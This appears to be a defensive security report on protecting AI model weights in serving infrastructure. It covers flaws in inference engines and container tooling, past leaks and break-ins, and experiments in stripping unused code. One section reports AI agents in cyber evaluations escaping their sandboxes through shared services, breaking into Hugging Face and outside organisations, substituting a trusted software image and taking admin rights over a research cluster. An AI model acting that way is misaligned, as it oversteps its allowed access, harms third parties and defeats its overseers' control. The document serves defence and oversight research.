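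Requiring a login would not reliably have protected these endpoints, because the login checks also had flaws. Attackers could bypass vLLM's API-key check until version 0.22.0, and NixOS's *vLLM* lists that flaw with a severity score of 9.1. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* records a similar bypass in Triton, and Action1's *CVE-2026-24206* gives its score as 9.8. Blocking unneeded routes at a separate gateway or firewall is safer, because a mistake in the engine then doesn't reopen them.

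### Media parsers

Media parsers, which decode images, audio and video, are complex programs that customers have to be able to reach if the model accepts such files. GCVE's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026), a copy of an advisory by vLLM's maintainers, describes two flaws that together allowed remote code execution on servers with a video model. An error message revealed a memory address, and a doctored video could overwrite memory through a fault in the video decoder of OpenCV, an outside library that vLLM uses. Requiring an API key did not prevent the attack because one route processed the video before checking the key.

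The vLLM maintainers fixed the problem in version 0.14.1, but GitLab lists a later advisory about another part of the software that still revealed memory addresses.

Other flaws concern how the server fetches files. A customer who supplies the web address of an image may be able to trick the server into requesting an internal address that the customer could not reach directly. GitLab lists four flaws of this type in vLLM for 2025 and 2026, including one in code that three earlier repairs had missed. CERT/CC's July note includes a similar flaw in SGLang that could also expose local files. An operator can prevent requests to internal addresses by fetching images on a separate machine and blocking the inference server's outgoing connections, but this does not stop the server from reading its own files.

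### Escape from a container to its host

Many operators run the engine in a container, and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects the container to the accelerators. To make this connection, the toolkit runs a helper program with administrator rights on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that the helper accepted settings from the container image. A hostile image could make the helper run the attacker's code, which would give the attacker full control of the host, including any other customer's models on it.

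The attacker needs someone to run the hostile image but does not need to reach the host over a network. On a cloud service that accepts customers' containers, a customer could submit the hostile image. A developer that runs only its own signed images on its own hardware is less exposed, although an intruder could still tamper with the images before they are signed.

Wiz had found a similar escape in the same toolkit a year earlier. Wiz concludes that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and recommends adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine. Senges, who described Synacktiv's server, agreed that virtual machines would probably isolate better, but found them slower and harder to manage. He instead ran the container under an account with few rights on the host. This limits what an intruder gains from many kinds of escape, but the container still shares Nvidia's driver with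 the host, so a flaw in the driver could bypass this protection.

The following table compares three of the flaws:

| | SGLang weight transfer | vLLM video decoding | NVIDIA Container Toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue number | CVE-2026-15978 | CVE-2026-22778 | CVE-2025-23266 |
| Precondition | Attacker can reach the endpoints; no API keys set | Server runs a model that accepts video | Someone runs a hostile container image |
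| Consequence for the weights | Attacker receives a full copy | Attacker runs commands on the server and may reach the weights | Attacker controls the host and can copy or alter the models on it |
| Severity score | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Fix | No patch at publication; restrict access and disable the endpoints | Version 0.14.1 | Version 1.17.8, or switch off one helper function |

### Which measure would have stopped each flaw

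The Orca, CERT/CC and Wiz reports and the vLLM video advisory together describe 16 flaws, if each chain of flaws counts as one. Suppose an operator serves a model that accepts text, images and video but produces only text. The next table counts each flaw once, under the first measure that would have been enough:

- Removal, if the operator could have left out the faulty part or switched it off.
- Closing, if the operator might need the part but outsiders had no need to reach it.
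- Only a patch, if customers' requests had to reach it.

| Class | Removal | Closing | Only a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loading through an internal port | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe loading of other data | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Debugging, administrative and weight-update endpoints | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Media parsers and file uploads | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Container escape | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **5** | **2** |

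Removal or closing would have stopped 14 of the 16 flaws, but that number depends on what the operator needs. If the same operator also generated images with SGLang, removal would have stopped only six flaws and closing seven, leaving three that required a patch. An operator that accepted only text would probably not have needed a patch for any of the flaws.

Thirteen of the 16 flaws are in SGLang, so the tally mainly describes one project. It also relies on hindsight, because before the reports came out, an operator couldn't have known which optional features were faulty and would have had to switch off everything the service did not need.

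About 20 of the 37 vLLM flaws that GitLab lists for 2026 only let an attacker crash or overload the server, usually with an ordinary-looking request. Operators can rarely prevent these attacks by removing features, because customers need the features that process their requests. But a crash does not by itself give the attacker the weights.

### Time to a fix, and AI-assisted flaw finding

Nvidia took 81 days to patch Triton after Wiz's report and 59 days to patch the container toolkit. Wiz published both flaws only after Nvidia had patched them, so operators could update as soon as they learned of them. Operators still have to update often. SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models* reports that Nvidia fixed more than a dozen other Triton flaws at the same time as the three Wiz reported, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory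 (AV26-900)* (2026) announced more in September 2026.

Some flaws in SGLang became public before a patch was available. Orca published its findings 35 days after reporting them because the maintainers had not replied, and CERT/CC published notes in May and July 2026. Until a patch arrives, operators can only switch off the affected feature, restrict access to it or accept the risk, while attackers can already read a description of the flaw.

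It is unclear how quickly attackers exploit such flaws. Orca knew of no attacks using the flaws it found when it published, but working demonstrations existed, and it expected that turning them into attacks would be easy. heise online's *AI Tools* reported no signs of attacks using the 2026 flaws in Triton and DALI, Nvidia's library for processing images and video. Neither report dates a first attack, so they don't show how long exploitation typically takes after disclosure. The lack of known attacks is also weak evidence of safety, because victims may not notice a theft or report it.

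There is better evidence that several people can find the same flaw at about the same time. Three parties independently reported one of the vLLM port flaws. *Three RCEs in SGLang* says Antiproof's researchers independently found one of the flaws Orca had found and reported it on 10 March 2026, five weeks after Orca reported it and a day before Orca published. An attacker could also have found it during those weeks.

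AI tools may be speeding up such discoveries. GitLab lists 18 vLLM advisories for 2025 and 37 for 2026 so far, although it omits some flaws listed in other databases. At least six of the 2026 advisories describe an incomplete earlier fix or a flaw closely resembling a known one. AI tools are well suited to the repetitive work of searching a large body of code for similar flaws, but GitLab's summaries generally omit how the flaws were found. New features and greater interest in vLLM could also explain the increase, so the figures do not measure the effect of AI.

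The kinds of flaw also changed. Unsafe loading accounted for seven of the 18 entries in 2025 but almost none in 2026, when most entries concerned crashes and overload. The number of advisories doubled, probably without doubling the number of ways to reach the weights.

AI may also introduce flaws. Oligo warns that code-generation tools such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common programming examples, including unsafe ones.

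If AI makes flaws easier to find, both attackers and defenders benefit. Operators then have more reason to remove features as well as patch flaws, since they can't patch flaws that only an attacker has found.

### What flaw records leave out

Researchers mostly examine software they can download, such as vLLM and SGLang, whose code is public. Outsiders cannot inspect an engine that a frontier developer has written for its own use, so a long list of flaws in SGLang does not show that it is less safe than a private engine with no published flaws. Some developers do use open engines. Oligo cites SGLang's own list of adopters, which includes xAI. But outsiders cannot tell from that list which version or features a company runs, or whether it serves its most valuable models that way.

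Commercial interests also influence what gets published. Oligo, Orca and Wiz sell security products, and finding a dramatic flaw in well-known AI software brings them good publicity. The flaws are well supported, since maintainers or CERT/CC confirmed most of them. The companies' claims about how many organisations are at risk deserve more caution.

A flaw in serving software does not by itself mean that an attacker can steal weights from a deployed system. Researchers usually demonstrate flaws on a test server with the faulty feature switched on and no gateway or firewall in front of it. Even the SGLang weight-transfer flaw, which lets an attacker read the weights and send them out, requires access to endpoints that a careful operator would have blocked. The attacker would then still have to get the copy past any egress limit on the network.

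## Leaks, thefts and break-ins on record

A search of the news up to early November 2026 found no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights from the machines that serve it. The weights known to have leaked came from other copies, such as one that a company had given to a customer. Intruders have often broken into AI infrastructure, but they mostly took credentials, computing time and data other than weights.

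| Case | Route | Loss | Effect of a smaller serving surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Break-in to code repositories | Weights and source code | Probably none |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | A copy meant for approved researchers | Weights | None |
| Mistral, 2024 | An early customer's copy | Compressed weights of an older model | None on Mistral's own servers |
| Ray clusters, from 2023 | Job interface open to the internet | Computing time and credentials | Closing the interface would have kept the attackers out |
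| LiteLLM, 2026 | Malicious versions of a software package | Credentials | Images with fixed package versions avoided it |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | AI agents that got out of OpenAI's evaluation environment | Credentials, code and datasets | Less network reach would have made the escape harder |
| Three organisations, 2026 | Claude models under evaluation, with an open internet connection | Credentials and some production data | Closing the connection would have prevented all three break-ins |

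### Weights that leaked

NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images, had the weights of its image models stolen in October 2022. It reported that someone had broken into its GitHub account and other repositories. The files soon appeared on file-sharing networks, and people began running the models on their own computers. Because the reported break-in was to repositories, removing tools from NovelAI's customer-facing servers would probably not have helped. A more direct defense is to store weights separately from code, in a place that fewer people and programs can read.

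In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to a full copy on the message board 4chan. The leak involved no break-in, and even perfectly secure servers would not have prevented it, because Meta had already sent the weights to other people.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. He said the copy carried a watermark, which can help an owner trace a leak but doesn't prevent one. Running less software on the customer's server wouldn't have stopped an employee who was allowed to read the file. A hardware enclave might have, if it had let the customer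 run the model without seeing the weights.

These models were also much easier to move than a current frontier model. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a fifteenth the size of a trillion-weight model. The leaks are therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to get a frontier model past an egress limit.

### Open interfaces and stolen computing time

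Ray is an open-source system for spreading Python programs across many machines. Developers use it for training, and vLLM can use it to serve a model that is too large for one machine. Ray's job interface runs whatever code a caller submits. By default it did not require a login, because Ray's developers expected operators to keep their clusters on private networks.

Many operators left their Ray clusters exposed to the internet. In March 2024, Oligo, which later published *ShadowMQ*, reported that attackers had been taking over exposed clusters since at least September 2023, installing cryptocurrency miners and collecting passwords and keys. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay. In November 2025, it described a second wave in which the attackers' software spread from one cluster to the next, and it counted more than 200,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet.

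ShadowRay is the clearest case for closing interfaces. Ray's developers regarded the missing login as a design choice, so operators could not rely on a patch. A firewall rule would have kept outsiders away from the job interface, which customers had no reason to use. An intruder who could submit jobs could probably have read any weights on the cluster, but neither wave of attacks led to a known theft of a frontier model.

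Many criminals appear to want to use a model more than to steal its weights. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes cases in which intruders ran AI models at their victims' expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant investigated the cases and found bills of up to $1 million. In one case, an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and passed the stolen access to a resale service, which charged its customers about $60 a month. Most intruders got in with a stolen cloud credential, but one exploited a flaw in a gateway.

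A thief can use a stolen key immediately on the victim's hardware, but needs accelerators to run stolen weights. Competitors may prefer to imitate a model by training their own on its answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies accused six companies based in China of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. A state that wants to run a model without its owner watching has more reason to steal the weights, and is more likely to hide the theft successfully.

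Attackers constantly search for open model servers. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. In most of them, the sender was looking for models, trying stolen keys or probing for exposed configuration files. Targets of such attacks include model servers left open by default and hastily set up internal test systems.

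IT Brew describes scanners that sent about 27,000 queries asking how many states the United States has, to find models that needed no login and tell them apart. Blocking outside connections to internal model servers stops these scans, but not someone with a stolen key, who uses the same interface as paying customers.

### Attacks through software suppliers

An operator can also install an attacker's code by accident. LiteLLM is a gateway program that lets developers call many companies' models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. According to the security company Trend Micro (2026), these versions stole cloud credentials, keys for remote logins and secrets from Kubernetes, a system for managing containers.

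LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their build pipeline (*Security Update*, 2026). Security tools are therefore part of the attack surface too, especially if they run on the machines that produce a release. The maintainers later checked the last 20 versions and reported no signs of further compromise (LiteLLM, 2026). An outside company, Veria Labs, reviewed that check.

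Accounts differ on how long the compromised packages were available. The maintainers say PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, whereas NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives a window of almost three hours. Any machine that installed the latest version during this period could have received the malicious code.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the maintainers had pinned its dependencies, listing the exact version of each package to install. A production server without a package manager could not have downloaded the bad version either. But if an operator's build machine had downloaded it that morning, the malicious code would have gone into the finished image and then onto every server. Removing the package manager from the servers helps against this kind of attack only if the build machine also uses pinned, checked versions.

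LiteLLM usually runs at the gateway, away from the weights, but credentials stolen there can help an intruder reach other systems, particularly if the gateway's account can also access storage.

Files left over from development can leak information without an attacker. Anthropic accidentally included a source map in a public release of Claude Code, its programming tool. A source map links finished code to the original source for debugging. WatchGuard's *Claude Code’s Accidental Source Leak Shows How Fast Attackers Exploit Curiosity* reports that the file exposed much of the program's source, and that attackers soon used fake copies to spread malware.

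Futurism's *Rules For Thee* reports that Anthropic said the Claude Code leak exposed no weights, and that the company asked for the removal of more than 8,000 copies. Claude Code runs on users' computers, so the leak was not a serving machine failure. A similar oversight could leave debugging files in a server image and help an intruder, but an operator can check for such files automatically before each release.

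### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards switched off. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents working on these unsolved tasks began looking for answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

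According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 servers that process datasets, took full control of at least one machine, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several clusters.

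Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to the company's data-processing system, where a malicious dataset could make a server run code. The company closed the two features involved. It found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. These findings matter to other operators because many download models and software from Hugging Face.

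*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside investigators found during six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

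OpenAI, not the investigators, set the period examined as 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a separate summary of the findings. Records from Hugging Face, the victim, provide a check and contain about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

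Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face lists model weights among the losses. The largest stolen file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes. A model with a trillion two-byte weights would be about 2,700 times as large, so the incident does not show that the agents could have moved one unnoticed. But the agents did break in and spread, the first two steps of a theft, without anyone directing them.

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. In an attack that began on 9 July, they replaced a trusted software image in an internal store with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement. In a serving system, the same kind of substitution could put hostile code on machines that hold the weights. On 19 July, in a separate attack, the agents gained administrator rights over a research cluster and obtained access tokens for a service that stores secrets.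 OpenAI said the agents' activity did not affect customer data or its products.

### Network reach during evaluations

OpenAI's evaluation machines had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach shared internal services, and the agents used one of these to get online. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access is not enough if a test environment can reach systems that provide an indirect route.

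Suppose a test machine's firewall lets it contact only a store of software packages, but the store can contact the internet. An intruder who takes control of the store can reach everything the store can. An operator therefore has to trace an evaluation environment's connections through every shared service to work out its network reach, and cut the connections the test doesn't need. For example, installing packages beforehand removes the need for a package store during the test. Some tests need to download software or browse the web, so this option doesn't suit every test.

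Anthropic's models got out by a simpler route, through an internet connection that was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

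In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It used well-known methods, including reading credentials from a debugging page the company had left open to the internet. Removing that page would have closed one route in, but the application had other weaknesses.

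A basic connection test before each evaluation would probably have revealed Anthropic's mistake, but it would have missed OpenAI's because the machines there had no direct connection. Detecting an indirect route requires examining what an attacker could do with control of each shared service.

The two cases also differ in which of the developer's own systems the models could reach. Anthropic says its evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, so the open connection endangered outsiders but did not lead the models to those systems. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment into a research cluster and reached its secrets. This supports keeping evaluation harnesses off the machines and networks that hold weights, even when the harness is sandboxed.

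Both companies were describing their own mistakes and had reasons to present them favourably, but their accounts still contain embarrassing details, such as warnings that staff missed. The victim's investigation and the METR report add to the evidence about OpenAI. An outside review of Anthropic's incidents by METR was still under discussion when the company published its account.

### Thefts that nobody noticed or reported

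Copying weights leaves the original in place, so unusual traffic or a few log entries may be the owner's only sign of a theft. In several of these cases, victims noticed the intrusion late or by luck. The LiteLLM malware was discovered because a bug in it crashed infected machines, and Trend Micro believes it would otherwise have kept stealing secrets. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations its models had entered, and neither had noticed. Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July, though the earliest of those incidents dated from April.

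OpenAI had several warnings before it connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team in late May saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A security alert followed on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. If a leading developer can take weeks to understand what its own agents are doing on its own network, a skilled thief trying to hide might go unnoticed for longer.

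The absence of known thefts proves little, because nobody knows what proportion of thefts become public. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three thefts have taken place and each has a one-in-five chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that none is public is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If each theft instead had a four-in-five chance of becoming public, the chance that none is public would be under 1%, and having no known thefts would be good evidence that three thefts had not happened.

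A company that discovers a theft may keep it secret, because disclosure can alarm customers and investors and the law often does not require it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that the Hugging Face break-in seemingly would not count as a reportable incident under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. California's law mentions unauthorised access to weights, but requires a report only if it results in death or injury. A quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service would rarely meet that condition. Companies can also delay disclosure. Transformer notes that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose a separate incident in which a model posted results on GitHub against instructions.

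Case reports also leave out the attacks that failed. Oligo counted Ray servers open to the internet, but not the well-protected clusters that attackers tried and gave up on. Symantec's decoy recorded attempts against a server that was meant to look unprotected. Anthropic's review is unusual in giving a total, and the six runs amount to about one in 23,500 evaluation runs. Most of those runs may never have involved an attempt to leave the test environment, so the rate does not measure how well the environment contained such attempts.

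Because the recorded cases omit failed attacks, they can show that an open interface let attackers in, but not how much closing it reduces the risk of theft. Estimating that reduction would require records of both successful and failed attacks on similar servers with and without the interface.

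## Experiments in removing unused code

Debloating means removing code from a program or system image that its workload does not use. Researchers have compared machine-learning software before and after debloating, which is rarely possible with records of past break-ins. But they measured size, speed and known vulnerabilities, which are at best indirect signs of how hard the weights are to steal.

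### Deleting whole files

Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, tested 15 containers built on PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two most popular machine-learning frameworks. Four of the containers served a model, and the rest trained or tuned one. The method had four steps:

1. Run the container on its intended task, such as classifying images.
2. Log its system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, e.g. to open a file.
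3. Delete every file that the log shows no program opened.
4. Run the task again to check that the smaller container still works.

The researchers used Cimplifier, a tool they had to modify because it missed some of the files that complex workloads open. They also tried DockerSlim, but it broke the containers by deleting accelerator libraries they needed.

The deleted files made up 36% to 80% of each container's size, and more than half in 13 of the 15. The four serving containers changed as follows:

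| Framework and model served | Size | Known vulnerabilities | Rated critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, BERT (text) | 4.54 to 1.90 GB | 693 to 46 | 28 to 13 |
| PyTorch, ResNet (images) | 4.49 to 1.94 GB | 692 to 33 | 28 to 12 |
| TensorFlow, BERT (text) | 8.43 to 2.25 GB | 887 to 8 | 51 to 0 |
| TensorFlow, ResNet (images) | 8.43 to 3.92 GB | 887 to 8 | 51 to 0 |

In total across all 15 containers, some of which share an image, deleting unused files removed 76% of the known vulnerabilities but only 21% of those rated critical. Most of the critical ones were in files that the tasks opened, which this method has to keep.

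Deleting unused code had almost no effect on speed once a container was running. The ResNet server on TensorFlow took 1.1 seconds to respond before and after, and its accuracy did not change. New containers started sooner because there was less to download. In the best case, the time to fetch and start one fell from 216 seconds to 59.

### Deleting code inside libraries

Cimplifier keeps a whole file even if the task uses only a small part of it. After deletion, shared libraries (files of compiled code that several programs can use) took up most of the space in the machine-learning containers. Zhang and Ali-Eldin therefore built Negativa-ML, which removes code from inside these libraries, and tested it on ten workloads and more than 300 libraries (*The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, 2025). One workload used vLLM to run Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights.

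Negativa-ML records which functions the workload uses on the CPU. For the GPU, it intercepts a call that Nvidia's software makes once for each kernel, the first time the CPU needs it. Kernels can also launch other kernels, which the tool doesn't detect. These are in the same block of code as the kernel that launches them, so the tool keeps the whole block around each recorded kernel. It then overwrites the unused code with zeros. In one test, recording the kernels made the workload take 41% longer, but an operator needs to do this only once, before deployment.

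For vLLM on an Nvidia T4 accelerator, the tool shrank the libraries by 48%, from 3.9 gigabytes to about 2. It removed 93% of the processor functions and 72% of the accelerator code. However, about 89% of the accelerator blocks it removed were for other chip generations. According to Zhang and Ali-Eldin, such blocks cannot be loaded on the T4, so an attacker would have gained little from them.

The effect on memory and speed depended on how the software loaded its code:

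| Reduction for vLLM running Llama 2 | T4 | H100, all kernels loaded at start | H100, kernels loaded when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory on the host | 11.8% | 18.0% | 0.3% |
| Peak memory on the accelerator | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Running time of a short test | 12.7% | 13.9% | 8.3% |

The test on the T4 took 43 seconds, so the saving was about five seconds, mostly from loading less code at startup. A server that runs for weeks would hardly benefit. The memory savings also nearly disappeared when the H100 loaded kernels only as needed.

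*MergeShuffle* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2026) presents a follow-up tool for efficiently rebuilding a library once another tool has identified the code to keep. Zhang and Ali-Eldin report libraries up to 60% smaller, with up to 16% less memory use and 32% less running time. The tool fills the gaps left by deleted code with an instruction that interrupts the program, so a program that reaches a gap should stop instead of continuing with damaged instructions.

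### Why rarely used code fails later

Both experiments on machine-learning software tested the stripped software on the same task used to decide which code to keep. That test can miss the removal of code that the software needs only occasionally. If an operator records which code an inference engine runs during one day of ordinary requests, the record may omit the code that renews a security certificate every 90 days, recovers from an accelerator fault or reports a full disk. The stripped engine could then pass its tests but fail months later, possibly while staff are dealing with another fault.

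Changing the model can cause the same problem sooner. Zhang and Ali-Eldin compared the kernels that five workloads used from PyTorch's main accelerator library. For each pair of workloads, they calculated the overlap by dividing the number of kernels that both used by the number that either used. The overlap was 24% between training and running the same small language model, and only 7% to 8% between running Llama 2 and each of the other four workloads. The CPU functions overlapped much more, with at least 73% in common. An operator who strips kernels therefore has to repeat the recording for each new model, and probably for each new type of accelerator.

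Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, measured how much necessary code debloating tools delete. Two researchers independently reduced each of 11 programs by hand to a single function, keeping the error handling that the function needed. The team then compared these versions with the output of eight tools.

Blade and Chisel, which decide what to keep by running tests, deleted on average 71% and 73% of the lines that the researchers had kept, and 94% in the worst case. Three tools that analyse a program's code without relying on test runs deleted little necessary code, but on average they kept 66% to 85% of the functions that they should have removed.

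Some of the missing code handled errors. One stripped program went into an endless loop when given invalid input. Another tool deleted the locks that stop parallel threads from changing the same data at once, which can cause faults that may appear only under heavy load. In a third case, a tool removed a safety check from the Linux command for deleting files, then tested the damaged command, which deleted part of the test system and crashed it.

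Debloating can also create new vulnerabilities. After one tool removed the code that sets a variable's starting value, a program for creating directories could reveal parts of its memory in the directory names. A similar fault in an inference engine could expose users' prompts or even fragments of the weights.

Better tests would catch some of these faults. But Bilal and colleagues note that test suites normally vary the input and not the environment, so they never trigger the code that handles a failing disk. An operator would have to cause such failures deliberately during the recording. Removing code by hand avoids many of these mistakes. The researchers cut the web server nginx by 56% this way, but they describe the work as time-intensive.

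### How often debloating tools work

The broadest comparison, *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023), tested ten tools on 20 ordinary C and C++ programs, using 12 measures of performance, correctness and security. It began with 31 candidate tools, but many were unavailable, would not run or could not easily be adapted to new programs.

In 42.5% of the attempts, the resulting program or library passed a performance test. For programs of medium or high complexity, such as web servers, 22% did. The researchers then spent up to 12 hours testing each of the 90 successful versions against its original with varied inputs. They found that 25 had errors or crashed and another 39 still contained features that the tool should have removed. The remaining 26 versions amounted to 13% of all attempts.

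Twenty of those 26 came from two tools that remove only library functions the program can never call. The code removed most reliably was therefore code that an attacker could not normally reach through the program, so removing it is likely to bring little security benefit.

Removing unused code can still have some security benefit, because an attacker who has already corrupted a program's memory can sometimes make it jump to code that never normally runs. Attackers do this by chaining together short pieces of existing code, called gadgets. Brown and colleagues measured whether the stripped programs contained fewer useful gadgets, and mostly found no significant change. One tool made the four most complex programs noticeably easier to attack in this way.

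Stripping improved security most clearly by moving the gadgets. In 109 of 136 stripped versions, no gadget remained unchanged at its original address, so attackers would need to rewrite an attack made for the original program. This hinders those who reuse ready-made attacks, but a skilled attacker with a copy of the stripped program could adapt one.

Brown and colleagues had developed two of the ten tools, but one of these failed on every program, so their results don't seem biased toward their own work. None of their 20 programs was an inference engine. Zhang and colleagues got better results on containers, perhaps because deleting a whole file is simpler than rewriting a program and a container that serves only one model has a narrow task. But they also tested less strictly, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable. The safer course for an operator is to leave out whole packages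 and optional features when building the image, and to be wary of tools that remove code from within programs.

### Minimal container images

A minimal container image starts almost empty. The operator adds the program and the libraries it needs, and usually leaves out the shell and the package manager. Debloating aims for the same result by removing unused parts from an existing image, so its measurements give some idea of how small an image can become. Zhang and colleagues reprint earlier results for Cimplifier on nine ordinary containers. The nginx container shrank from 133 megabytes to 6, and a Python container from 119 to 30, but a container for storing other images shrank by only 15%.

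Most known vulnerabilities in widely used container images are in the parts that minimal images are meant to leave out. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) counted 43.1 million severe findings in images from Docker Hub, the largest public image store, and most were in operating-system packages. Images updated within the past year had a median of 414 known vulnerabilities, compared with 1,085 for those not updated in that time.

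An operator who replaces an old full image with a new minimal one may attribute an improvement to the smaller size when it came partly from newer packages. To separate the two effects, the operator could build a full image and a minimal one on the same day, from the same package versions, and compare them.

Building an image up from nothing also makes later maintenance easier. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) explains that vulnerability scanners rely largely on an image's list of installed packages. Zhang and colleagues found that debloating can delete the files scanners depend on, so scanners may miss vulnerable libraries that remain in a stripped image. They had to write their own check, which looked for the files linked to each known vulnerability. A minimal image can keep an accurate package list, so the operator can still see which of its libraries need a patch.

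### What vulnerability counts miss

In the TensorFlow container that served ResNet, removing unused code reduced the number of known vulnerabilities from 887 to 8. A single package, linux-libc-dev, accounted for 462 of the 887. It contains header files, which programmers use to compile software for Linux. Scanners list the Linux kernel's flaws under this package because it is built from the kernel's source code, but it does not contain the kernel itself. Containers use their host's kernel, so deleting the package did not fix any flaws in that kernel, and more than half of the apparent improvement made no difference to an attacker.

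The vulnerability count also depends on the scanner. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (2025) describes a comparison in which four scanners gave significantly different results for container images.

Vulnerability counts can also understate risk. Machine-learning packages took up most of the space in Zhang's containers but had very few known vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues asked whether these packages were safer or whether researchers had examined them less closely. The many flaws researchers found in vLLM and SGLang in 2025 and 2026 support the second explanation. The counts also leave out tools such as shells, which can help an intruder even if they have no flaws.

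A tool that records which files a program opens and deletes the rest wouldn't reliably remove the features behind those flaws either. For example, if the server loads the code for SGLang's weight-transfer endpoints when it starts, the tool keeps that code, so the operator still has to close the endpoints. If a feature is switched off and its files are never opened, the tool can delete them, which stops an intruder from switching the feature on later.

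Brown and colleagues left known vulnerabilities out of their security metrics because installing a patch for a known flaw is usually easier and less risky than debloating. Debloating might remove unknown flaws, but only if they happen to be in code the user doesn't need, and nobody can tell whether that has happened. The researchers also cite a case in which a tool that removed some known flaws brought back older ones.

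The first part of this argument is weaker for serving software, because some of SGLang's flaws became public before a patch existed. Past flaws can also provide a fairer test of whether debloating removes dangerous code before anyone knows it is dangerous. Researchers could strip a two-year-old version of an engine without looking at later reports, then count how many of the flaws discovered since were in the deleted code and within an attacker's reach.

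The number of bytes removed is an even weaker measure, since a small feature can matter more than gigabytes of unused accelerator code. In *MergeShuffle*, Zhang and Ali-Eldin give the example of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in an optional feature of the encryption library OpenSSL. Every build included the feature, but most users did not need it, and removing it would have protected them.

### An experiment that would measure theft

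To measure how removing unused code affects weight theft, researchers would need to have people attack both a full serving stack and a stripped one. They could give both stacks the same model, inference engine, monitoring and egress limit. The model would have worthless weights of a realistic size, so that a successful theft would do no harm. The researchers would give matched pairs of attack teams equal time and randomly assign one team from each pair to each stack. They would record whether each team got in, spread, read the weights and got them out, how long each step took, and whether anyone noticed.

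Some teams should start outside the system and others with control of the gateway, because removing a shell may make little difference until an attacker is inside. The researchers would also need to test closed interfaces and deleted tools separately to tell which helped.

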